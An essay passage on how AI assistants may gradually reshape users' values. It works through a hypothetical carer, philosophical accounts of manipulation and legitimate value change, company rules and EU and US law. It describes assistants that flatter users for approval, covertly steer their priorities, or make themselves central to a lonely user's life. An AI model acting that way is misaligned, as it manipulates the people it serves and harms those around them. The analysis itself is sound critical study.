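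Independence isn't always the right aim, either. Ines's father won't need less help next year. Christian accepts that care near the end of life can't lead to self-sufficiency, but suggests that it can still prepare a person for an experience of their own. One of Anthropic's interviewees, a Ukrainian who cannot speak, built a text-to-speech program with Claude to talk with friends almost live. Weaning him off it would make no sense. He will keep needing the program, but it lets him do more with other people, which on Christian's account is also a mark of good care.

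### From catering to caring

Rousse proposes that designers move "from catering to caring". A system caters when it gives people what they ask for or usually choose. It cares, in his sense, when it helps them keep up the activities through which they find out what matters to them. He suggests four questions for evaluating a product, and the table adds an observation that could help a developer answer each one.

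| Rousse's question | What a developer could look for |
|---|---|
| Does it widen or narrow what people notice as mattering? | Whether users take up things they had not searched for |
| Does it support or replace their own search for words? | Whether users can explain a message a week after sending it |
| Does it clarify a commitment or turn it into a recommendation? | Whether users can say what they gave up, and why |
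| Does it strengthen coordination between people or bypass it? | Whether users still make requests and settle problems directly |

Companies have some reason to build chatbots that agree with users. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three kinds of chatbot, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the one that agreed with them. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. The usual training methods may not correct for this. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, generated up to 32 answers to each, and selected the one that a standard reward model scored highest. This did not much change how often Claude took over.

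The four questions also leave designers to decide how much convenience to offer. Rousse wants them to resist making everything seamless, but an exhausted carer may need convenience to have any attention left. Filling in her father's benefit forms by hand probably won't make Ines care about him more, but cooking his dinner might. Another daughter might find cooking a chore and show her care by filling in the forms. A product can't sort tasks this way without information about the user, so it would have to ask her which ones she wants to keep doing herself.

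Rousse admits that he has stated the thesis in very general terms, and the evidence for his kind of design is still limited. The mathematics tutor that withheld answers prevented most of the harm from AI help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) similarly suggests that getting people to take fewer ready-made answers may preserve learning, but notes that such designs haven't yet left people better off than having no AI. Rousse wants AI to go further and strengthen the skills of care.

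A researcher at Cornell University has offered to work with Rousse on training a language model from a "constitution" based on the four skills. They could give some people this model and others an ordinary assistant for six months, then take both away for a few weeks. If the training works as intended, people who had used this model should find it easier to tell those close to them what they want from them, and those close to them should notice the difference.

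## When shaping values becomes wrongful steering, and what limits it

People owe many of their values to other people. A teacher gets a bored fourteen-year-old interested in history, or a woman sees how patient her friend is with a difficult mother and starts phoning her own mother. Schiller and colleagues defend a relational view of the self, on which autonomy can't mean freedom from such influence. A useful definition of wrongful influence has to exclude what the history teacher does. Anyone who objects when an AI system changes what someone cares about therefore has to explain what is wrong with that particular change.

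### Four marks of manipulation

The obvious complaint would be that the system manipulated her. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed earlier definitions of manipulation and found that they draw on four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They focused on systems that manipulate people even though no designer wants them to.

A system has an incentive to change someone if doing so would raise its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a diagram of what the system's actions affect, then checking whether any path from those actions to the reward runs through the person. Training for approval creates such a path, as Ines's weekly ratings showed. But a system may never act on the incentive, for example because it had too little training to discover it. A system can also manipulate people without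 any incentive, by copying manipulative dialogue from the novels it learned from.

Carroll and colleagues say a system intends an effect if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This definition doesn't imply that the system has a mind. One proposed test is to change what the behaviour achieves and see whether the system adapts. Suppose an assistant praises Ines's ambition because ambitious users give higher ratings. If the developers removed that connection and the assistant switched to praising something else that raised its ratings, this would suggest intent. An assistant that favours careers only because it learned that preference from its training text would keep favouring them.

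The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that human manipulators need only an aim and some recklessness about how they achieve it. That description might fit a company that trains its model to win approval and never checks how this affects users, even if it doesn't fit the model.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Slow influence is usually covert, and the developer may not know about it either. It is hard to measure because people may be inclined to say yes when researchers ask whether an AI system changed them.

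Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, and someone who knows but doesn't agree has been coerced. The claim about coercion seems wrong. If Ines notices the assistant's constant flattery of her ambition and dislikes it, nobody has forced her to do anything. People also manipulate one another openly, as when a relative sighs that he supposes he'll spend Christmas alone. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns against relying on it in every case.

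To decide whether an influence harmed someone, we have to compare her with how she would otherwise have been. If we compare Ines with herself a year ago, we treat every change as damage. We could instead compare her with how she would be if she had never used an assistant, but we would have to guess, and she might have worn herself out by June. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues object that this would count a program that chooses the order of maths exercises as manipulative, though the program would be useless if it didn't change what pupils believe.

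Slow influence is usually covert and may follow an incentive, but it is often unintended, and people can disagree about whether it does harm. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her. Much slow influence would fall outside that definition because there is no objective to hide. It could still be wrong, just as a factory can poison a river without meaning to.

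### Would she have agreed beforehand?

Suppose Ines takes the promotion and spends a year asking an AI assistant about her workload, her tiredness and her father. The assistant never tells her to put her career first, but by the end of the year she does, and she sees her father every other Sunday. She could ask whether she would have agreed to this change beforehand, whether she agrees with it now, whether it came about through reasons she could examine, and whether she can still reverse it.

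She would probably have been horrified a year ago, but the philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to doubt such reactions in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people things they can't learn any other way, and also change what they want. Paul imagines an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they would never go back, but a human can't know what being a vampire is like, and the friends now judge it with a vampire's tastes.

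Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* contrasts deciding whether to have a child with deciding whether to take an umbrella, which depends on how likely rain is and how much a person minds getting wet. Someone considering parenthood may expect the child to change her values, so she has to decide whether to go by her present values or her later ones. If present values always took priority, people who love their freedom could never rightly become parents, however glad they would later be.

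Requiring prior agreement would therefore rule out some good changes. But a new parent usually knows that she is doing something that may change her, while Ines thought she was getting help with her calendar. Paul suggests that people can make choices like the parent's by asking whether they want to find out who they would become. It may be enough for someone to know that her values are at stake, even if she can't foresee the result. The assistant's influence still looks bad by that weaker standard.

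People can also agree beforehand to something that serves them badly. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends, who refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps and cancelled dinners because they hadn't met the daily step targets on their Fitbits. People buy these devices knowing that the numbers will motivate them. Nguyen calls this "value capture", which happens when a person's surroundings offer a simplified version of her rich or still-forming values, and that version comes to dominate her decisions without her adapting it to her own life. He counts it as capture even if she chose it knowingly.

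### Does she agree now?

Ines is content with her new life and would say so. The social theorist Jon Elster explained in *Sour Grapes* (1983) why contentment like hers might not settle the matter. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster calls preferences like the fox's "adaptive", because they adjust to what is available through a process the person doesn't notice or control. He contrasts them with "character planning", in which someone sets out to want what she can have.

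Ines's job keeps her at the office until eight, so she can't spend evenings with her father. She may have concluded that the visits mostly tired him, and an assistant that agreed each time would have helped her believe it. This differs from the worry about endorsement in Heidegger's account, because her working hours cause most of the harm and the assistant only makes them easier to accept.

Her firm could check by offering her the evenings back at the same salary. If she accepted at once, her preference had probably adapted to her hours. If she declined, she might really have changed, or she might have grown used to her new routine.

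Adaptation isn't always bad. A man who loses the use of his legs and comes to prefer swimming to hillwalking has adapted to what he can do, and few people would want to talk him out of the new preference.

Carroll and colleagues suggest a practical way to combine the two kinds of agreement. A platform could ask people in advance what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. This would have revealed a conflict between Ines's two answers, but not which one to follow. Carroll and colleagues also point out that platforms have a financial interest in ignoring some of the answers.

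### Did the change come through reasons she could examine?

If the assistant had argued openly that careers matter more than families, Ines could have disagreed. It seems reasonable to trust a change in someone's values more when they could see and weigh the reasons for it.

But people often come to value something before they can fully understand why it is worth valuing. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who take a music class to learn to appreciate music. They can't yet hear what they hope to love, so they rely on a hint of it and on trust in the teacher. Callard calls their reasons for taking the class "proleptic", meaning that the reasons anticipate a value the students only partly grasp. She argues that acting on such reasons is a rational way to acquire a value. If people had to act only on reasons they could fully examine, they couldn't take the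 class.

In Callard's account, an aspirant is trying to become someone who cares about something, such as music, whereas Ines wasn't trying to care less about her father. But a change can be good even if the person didn't seek it. Someone whose sister drags her to choir practice may be surprised to find that she loves singing.

Nguyen raises the opposite problem, that bad changes can come with very clear reasons. Before *US News & World Report* began to rank law schools, he writes, American students chose among them by visiting, talking to people and reading about each school's mission, which might be academic research, corporate law or work for the local community. According to the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, once the rankings began, most students simply aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them. A student who does this can justify her choice in one sentence.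 Nguyen observes that metrics make justification easy because people designed them to be easily understood.

Ines's career comes with a salary, a grade and a yearly review, but an evening in her father's kitchen has no such measures, so she could make a much clearer case for the career to an assistant or anyone else. If the conversations gave more weight to whichever concern she could defend best, her father would get less weight for reasons that have little to do with how much he matters.

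An assistant doesn't have to work this way. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes Nguyen's warning about technologies that present people with "a simplified, typically quantified version" of their values. A weekly chart of completed goals would fit that description, but a long conversation about what Ines wants from her evenings might help her adapt a general value to her own life, which is the opposite of capture. Nguyen also approves of using a simple target if the person stays in control of it. Someone might count steps for three months, then ask whether she feels better and drop the target if she doesn't, and an assistant could easily prompt that review.

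### Can she still reverse it?

Ines can resign, or go back to her old job if the firm will have her, so her situation is less worrying than that of someone who has sold her house to join a commune. But her father is getting worse, and if she changes her mind in two years, she can't get these evenings back.

Reversibility is also a poor sign of whether a change was good. Elster thought that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the lost option returns, whereas people can't undo what they have learned from experience. Someone who has seen what factory farming does to animals may be unable to return to her old indifference, but that doesn't make the change suspect.

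A change in values can also remove the desire to reverse it. People who have gambled too much often want to stop, but Ines no longer wants what she used to want, so she has no reason to use her freedom to go back. In practice, whether she reconsiders depends on whether something prompts her to, such as a free evening or an argument with her brother.

### Ammann's account of legitimate change

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, focuses on how a change in values comes about. She imagines three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, spends weeks listening closely, and could stop whenever he likes. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches one recommended video after another and becomes obsessed. All three end up with the same harmless taste, so if Elsa's change is worse than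 Daniel's, it must be because of how it happened.

Ammann proposes that a change of values is more legitimate the more the person determines its course and the better they can slow, stop or redirect it. Ammann finds Finley's case unclear, because he didn't set out to love jazz and the company's recommendations served its own interests, but nobody coerced him. Ines's year with the assistant is closest to Finley's case, because she chose to have each conversation but didn't choose where the conversations led her.

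People can apply this account without first agreeing on whether careers or families matter more. Developers can also act on it in advance by building assistants that point out a change while it is under way. In March, the assistant might have told Ines that she had mentioned her father in most conversations in January but hardly at all since.

Ammann presents the account as a starting point, and it has gaps. A person may sensibly commit herself to a process she can't stop, for example by handing a friend her cigarettes and telling him to ignore her pleas. Other people may also be affected. A taste for jazz affects hardly anyone else, but Ines's father has a stake in what she comes to care about. He has no say under the four questions or Ammann's account, so Ines could pass them all and still have treated him badly.

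Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* adds that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor hinder legitimate ones. The second duty is a reason not to score an assistant only by what Ines valued at the start.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith; current version published by Anthropic in January 2026) says that Claude should change people's beliefs and actions only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. Claude should be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks with so many people that a small push could affect society as a whole. It is acceptable for users to rely on Claude in ways they would "endorse on reflection". Someone who wants code needn't learn to write it, for example, but when someone comes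 to Claude for emotional support, Claude should care whether they have other support too.

The document also gives Claude a rule of thumb, which is to suspect manipulation if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects would upset them if they found out. This is a good check on deliberate tricks but much less useful against slow influence, which Claude would first have to notice. The standard of reflective endorsement has the weakness Elster identified, because the preferences a person reflects with may already have adapted.

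The constitution treats manipulating a user as a matter of honesty, which Askell and Carlsmith want to work almost like an absolute rule. Manipulation isn't among the constitution's absolute prohibitions, which cover things like weapons capable of mass casualties, so much is left to the model's judgment. This is probably unavoidable, since nobody has a precise definition of manipulation to put in a rule.

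OpenAI has taken a more rule-like approach to political manipulation. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. A model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities. The rule applies even to people who ask to be persuaded. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. The assistant should give him information and general arguments without tailoring its persuasion to him, because otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

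This sets aside the man's consent in order to protect others, a defensible choice in politics. The rule wouldn't help Ines, whose question isn't political. A more relevant section of the Model Spec, "Don't have an agenda", bars the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. But a model can lean towards careers without having an agenda, much as an economist may tend to notice prices.

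OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes two commitments about the company's own conduct. OpenAI intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. It also promises never to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity through its hidden instructions in products like ChatGPT. These commitments are valuable because they address incentives, which a company controls more directly than a model's manner. Outsiders would need access to the training process to check the first commitment.

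### How well models keep to the rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can teach behaviour that nobody intended. An outside audit, *SpecEval* (2025), tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used language models to judge the replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old, and the audit predates Anthropic's current constitution.

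OpenAI has since released its own test, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). The company reports broad improvement from one model to the next, but says a small part of this comes from judging older models by newer rules.

These tests can detect a model that flatters or pressures someone in a single reply. They are unlikely to detect what happened to Ines, because each reply might have passed. A tester would have to read a year of replies together and notice that the assistant had asked about her promotion forty times and about her father twice. Even then, the tester would still need to find out whether this pattern had affected her.

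### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes further than company rules because it carries penalties. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that violate it have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

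A system breaks the rule only if it uses one of these techniques and meets three further conditions. The technique must aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. It must lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have taken. And that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or someone else.

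The word "purposefully" seems to exclude slow, unintended influence. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, published while legislators were still negotiating the text, connects the word with the idea of intent used by Carroll and colleagues, so that "purposefully" separates a systematic pattern of manipulation from an accident. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the ban is broad enough to cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training without anybody intending it. The ban might then apply to an assistant that had learned to make users easier to please, but probably not to one that had merely picked up a general enthusiasm for careers.

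The harm threshold is a bigger obstacle. Significant harm means serious damage to things like a person's health or finances. The Act's preamble recognises that such harm can build up over time, but in a passage on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which a neighbouring clause bans. Ines is healthy and better paid than before. Her father may be lonelier, and harm to other people counts. But a lawyer would have to show that his loneliness amounted to significant harm and that an AI technique had caused it. The lawyer would also have to show what Ines would have decided without the assistant.

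Gradual value change could meet the legal threshold of significant harm in an extreme case, such as a companion chatbot that learned to make itself so central to a user's life that she stopped seeing her family, stopped taking her medication and spent her savings on the chatbot. The law would then punish the result of a process that had gone on for months. It offers much less protection when the priorities of a million people shift slightly and none of them suffers significant harm.

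### Laws on companion chatbots

Two American states have passed laws specifically on companion chatbots. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to remind users at least every three hours in a long conversation that they aren't talking to a human. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

California's law, SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts, and to tell users that a chatbot is artificial wherever a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it is human. Every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be children to take a break. People injured because an operator broke the law can sue.

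The crisis procedures address the worst known harms and could save lives. The reminders probably do little about influence on values, since the affirming replies in Cheng and colleagues' work influenced people just as much when they believed the replies came from an AI system. An earlier version of the California bill came closer to addressing this problem by requiring operators to take reasonable steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique slot machines use to keep people playing. Legislators removed that provision before the bill passed.

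### Civic AI

*Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, proposes building concern for other people into AI systems from the start. The institute's Caroline Green developed the proposal with Audrey Tang, a Taiwanese ambassador and former digital minister. It draws on the political theorist Joan Tronto, who described care as a process in which someone notices a need, takes responsibility for it, does the work competently, and then pays attention to how the person receiving the care responds.

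Civic AI turns these stages into principles for AI and adds solidarity between groups. It also adds "symbiosis", the principle that communities should create and govern AI systems for their own use. One model for this is vTaiwan, an online platform where Taiwanese citizens have helped work out policies.

The tests of value change left out the person who receives care. In Tronto's last stage, whether care is good depends partly on that person, so a developer who took Civic AI seriously would want to know how Ines's father had fared as well as whether Ines was satisfied. An assistant that served a whole family could ask him, with everyone's knowledge.

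The proposal is much weaker as a limit on what companies may do. It sets no threshold that a product could fail, and a principle like attentiveness might justify collecting a lot of information about a family. Communities can also pressure people into caring for relatives. If the assistant answered to Ines's relatives as well as to her, they might agree, as relatives often have, that the daughter should do the evenings. The Institute describes Civic AI as an addition to existing safety methods and not yet a finished framework. For now, it is more useful as a source of questions for developers, like Rousse's criteria for design, than as a standard for regulators.

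### Companies and the language of care

In *AI companies are adopting 'care language'* (July 2026), Green, Macaskill and Steffeney object to the "genuine care" in Anthropic's constitution and to products sold as companions or wellbeing assistants. They call it "care-washing" when such language hides conduct that serves the company. They argue that a company that profits from frequent use has a reason to keep a lonely person talking, when discouraging her would often be more caring. Frequent use also gives the company information about people when they are most vulnerable.

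They also worry that if people come to accept that software can care, they may expect less from one another and from care services. Governments, they add, may treat AI as a cheap solution and spend even less on the people, mostly women, who look after children and the old. In a shorter version, *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?*, Green notes that a public commission is about to ask people in England what adult social care is for, while technology companies are already giving their own answer.

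Green and colleagues are right that a company's statements don't prove how it behaves. Their criticism is less convincing about any particular company, because they quote what companies say without examining whether their conduct falls short of it. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not encourage reliance that isn't in a person's interest, which is close to what Green and colleagues want. Finding out whether Anthropic means it would require evidence of how Claude treats lonely users and what the company does when treating them well costs it money.

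They predict that people will lower their expectations of care, but offer no measurements. Part of this prediction also applies to Civic AI, which extends care to relationships between people and AI systems and even among AI systems, although such systems, according to the article, don't care as people do. Green and her co-authors also have a stake in their recommendations. They call for minimum standards specific to caregiving, which Green's institute is developing with FamTech.org, which Steffeney directs. The standards may still be a good idea, because named risks and enforceable rules would protect Ines's father more than a promise of genuine care.

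### Whether an AI system could be neutral

Many of these difficulties are hard to avoid because an assistant can influence people's values while helping them. Rahman and colleagues' chatbots briefly shifted people's priorities, even though the chatbots were not supposed to recommend anything.

Nobody has a clear idea of what zero influence would mean. Carroll and colleagues ask what a recommender system should be compared with: a random selection, a list in date order, a competitor's product, or no platform at all. Each comparison yields a different estimate of how much the system has changed its users. An assistant that never mentioned Ines's father unless she did would keep its own views out, but it would also make him easier to forget.

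Even-handedness is more achievable, at least in politics, where an assistant can make the best case for each party. The equivalent for Ines is unclear. Giving equal space to her job and her father would itself present them as two ways to spend the same hours, when she may once have thought of the evenings as simply part of her life.

The companies accept some of this. Askell and Carlsmith concede that the constitution isn't fully neutral between ethical positions, and hope that a wide range of people can feel reasonably comfortable with its value judgments. OpenAI says that deciding what is "helpful and safe" is inherently value-laden and that greater intelligence won't settle it. It reports collecting input on the Model Spec from over 1,000 people around the world. It adopted some of the suggested changes, deferred others and rejected the rest, so the final decision stayed with the company.

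A company's AI may also favour the company. Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* asks how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to someone comparing it with a competitor. The constitution says Claude shouldn't favour Anthropic's interests when helping users, and outsiders could test fairly easily whether Claude follows this by asking it for such comparisons.

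Since no assistant can be neutral, it would help users to know which way theirs leans. A company can publish its rules so that users know what it intends, but this won't reveal leanings that nobody planned. To find those, a developer could follow willing users of two versions of its assistant for a year, ask them and their families what had changed, and publish the results. Ines could then treat advice from an assistant known to favour careers as she would treat advice from an ambitious friend.
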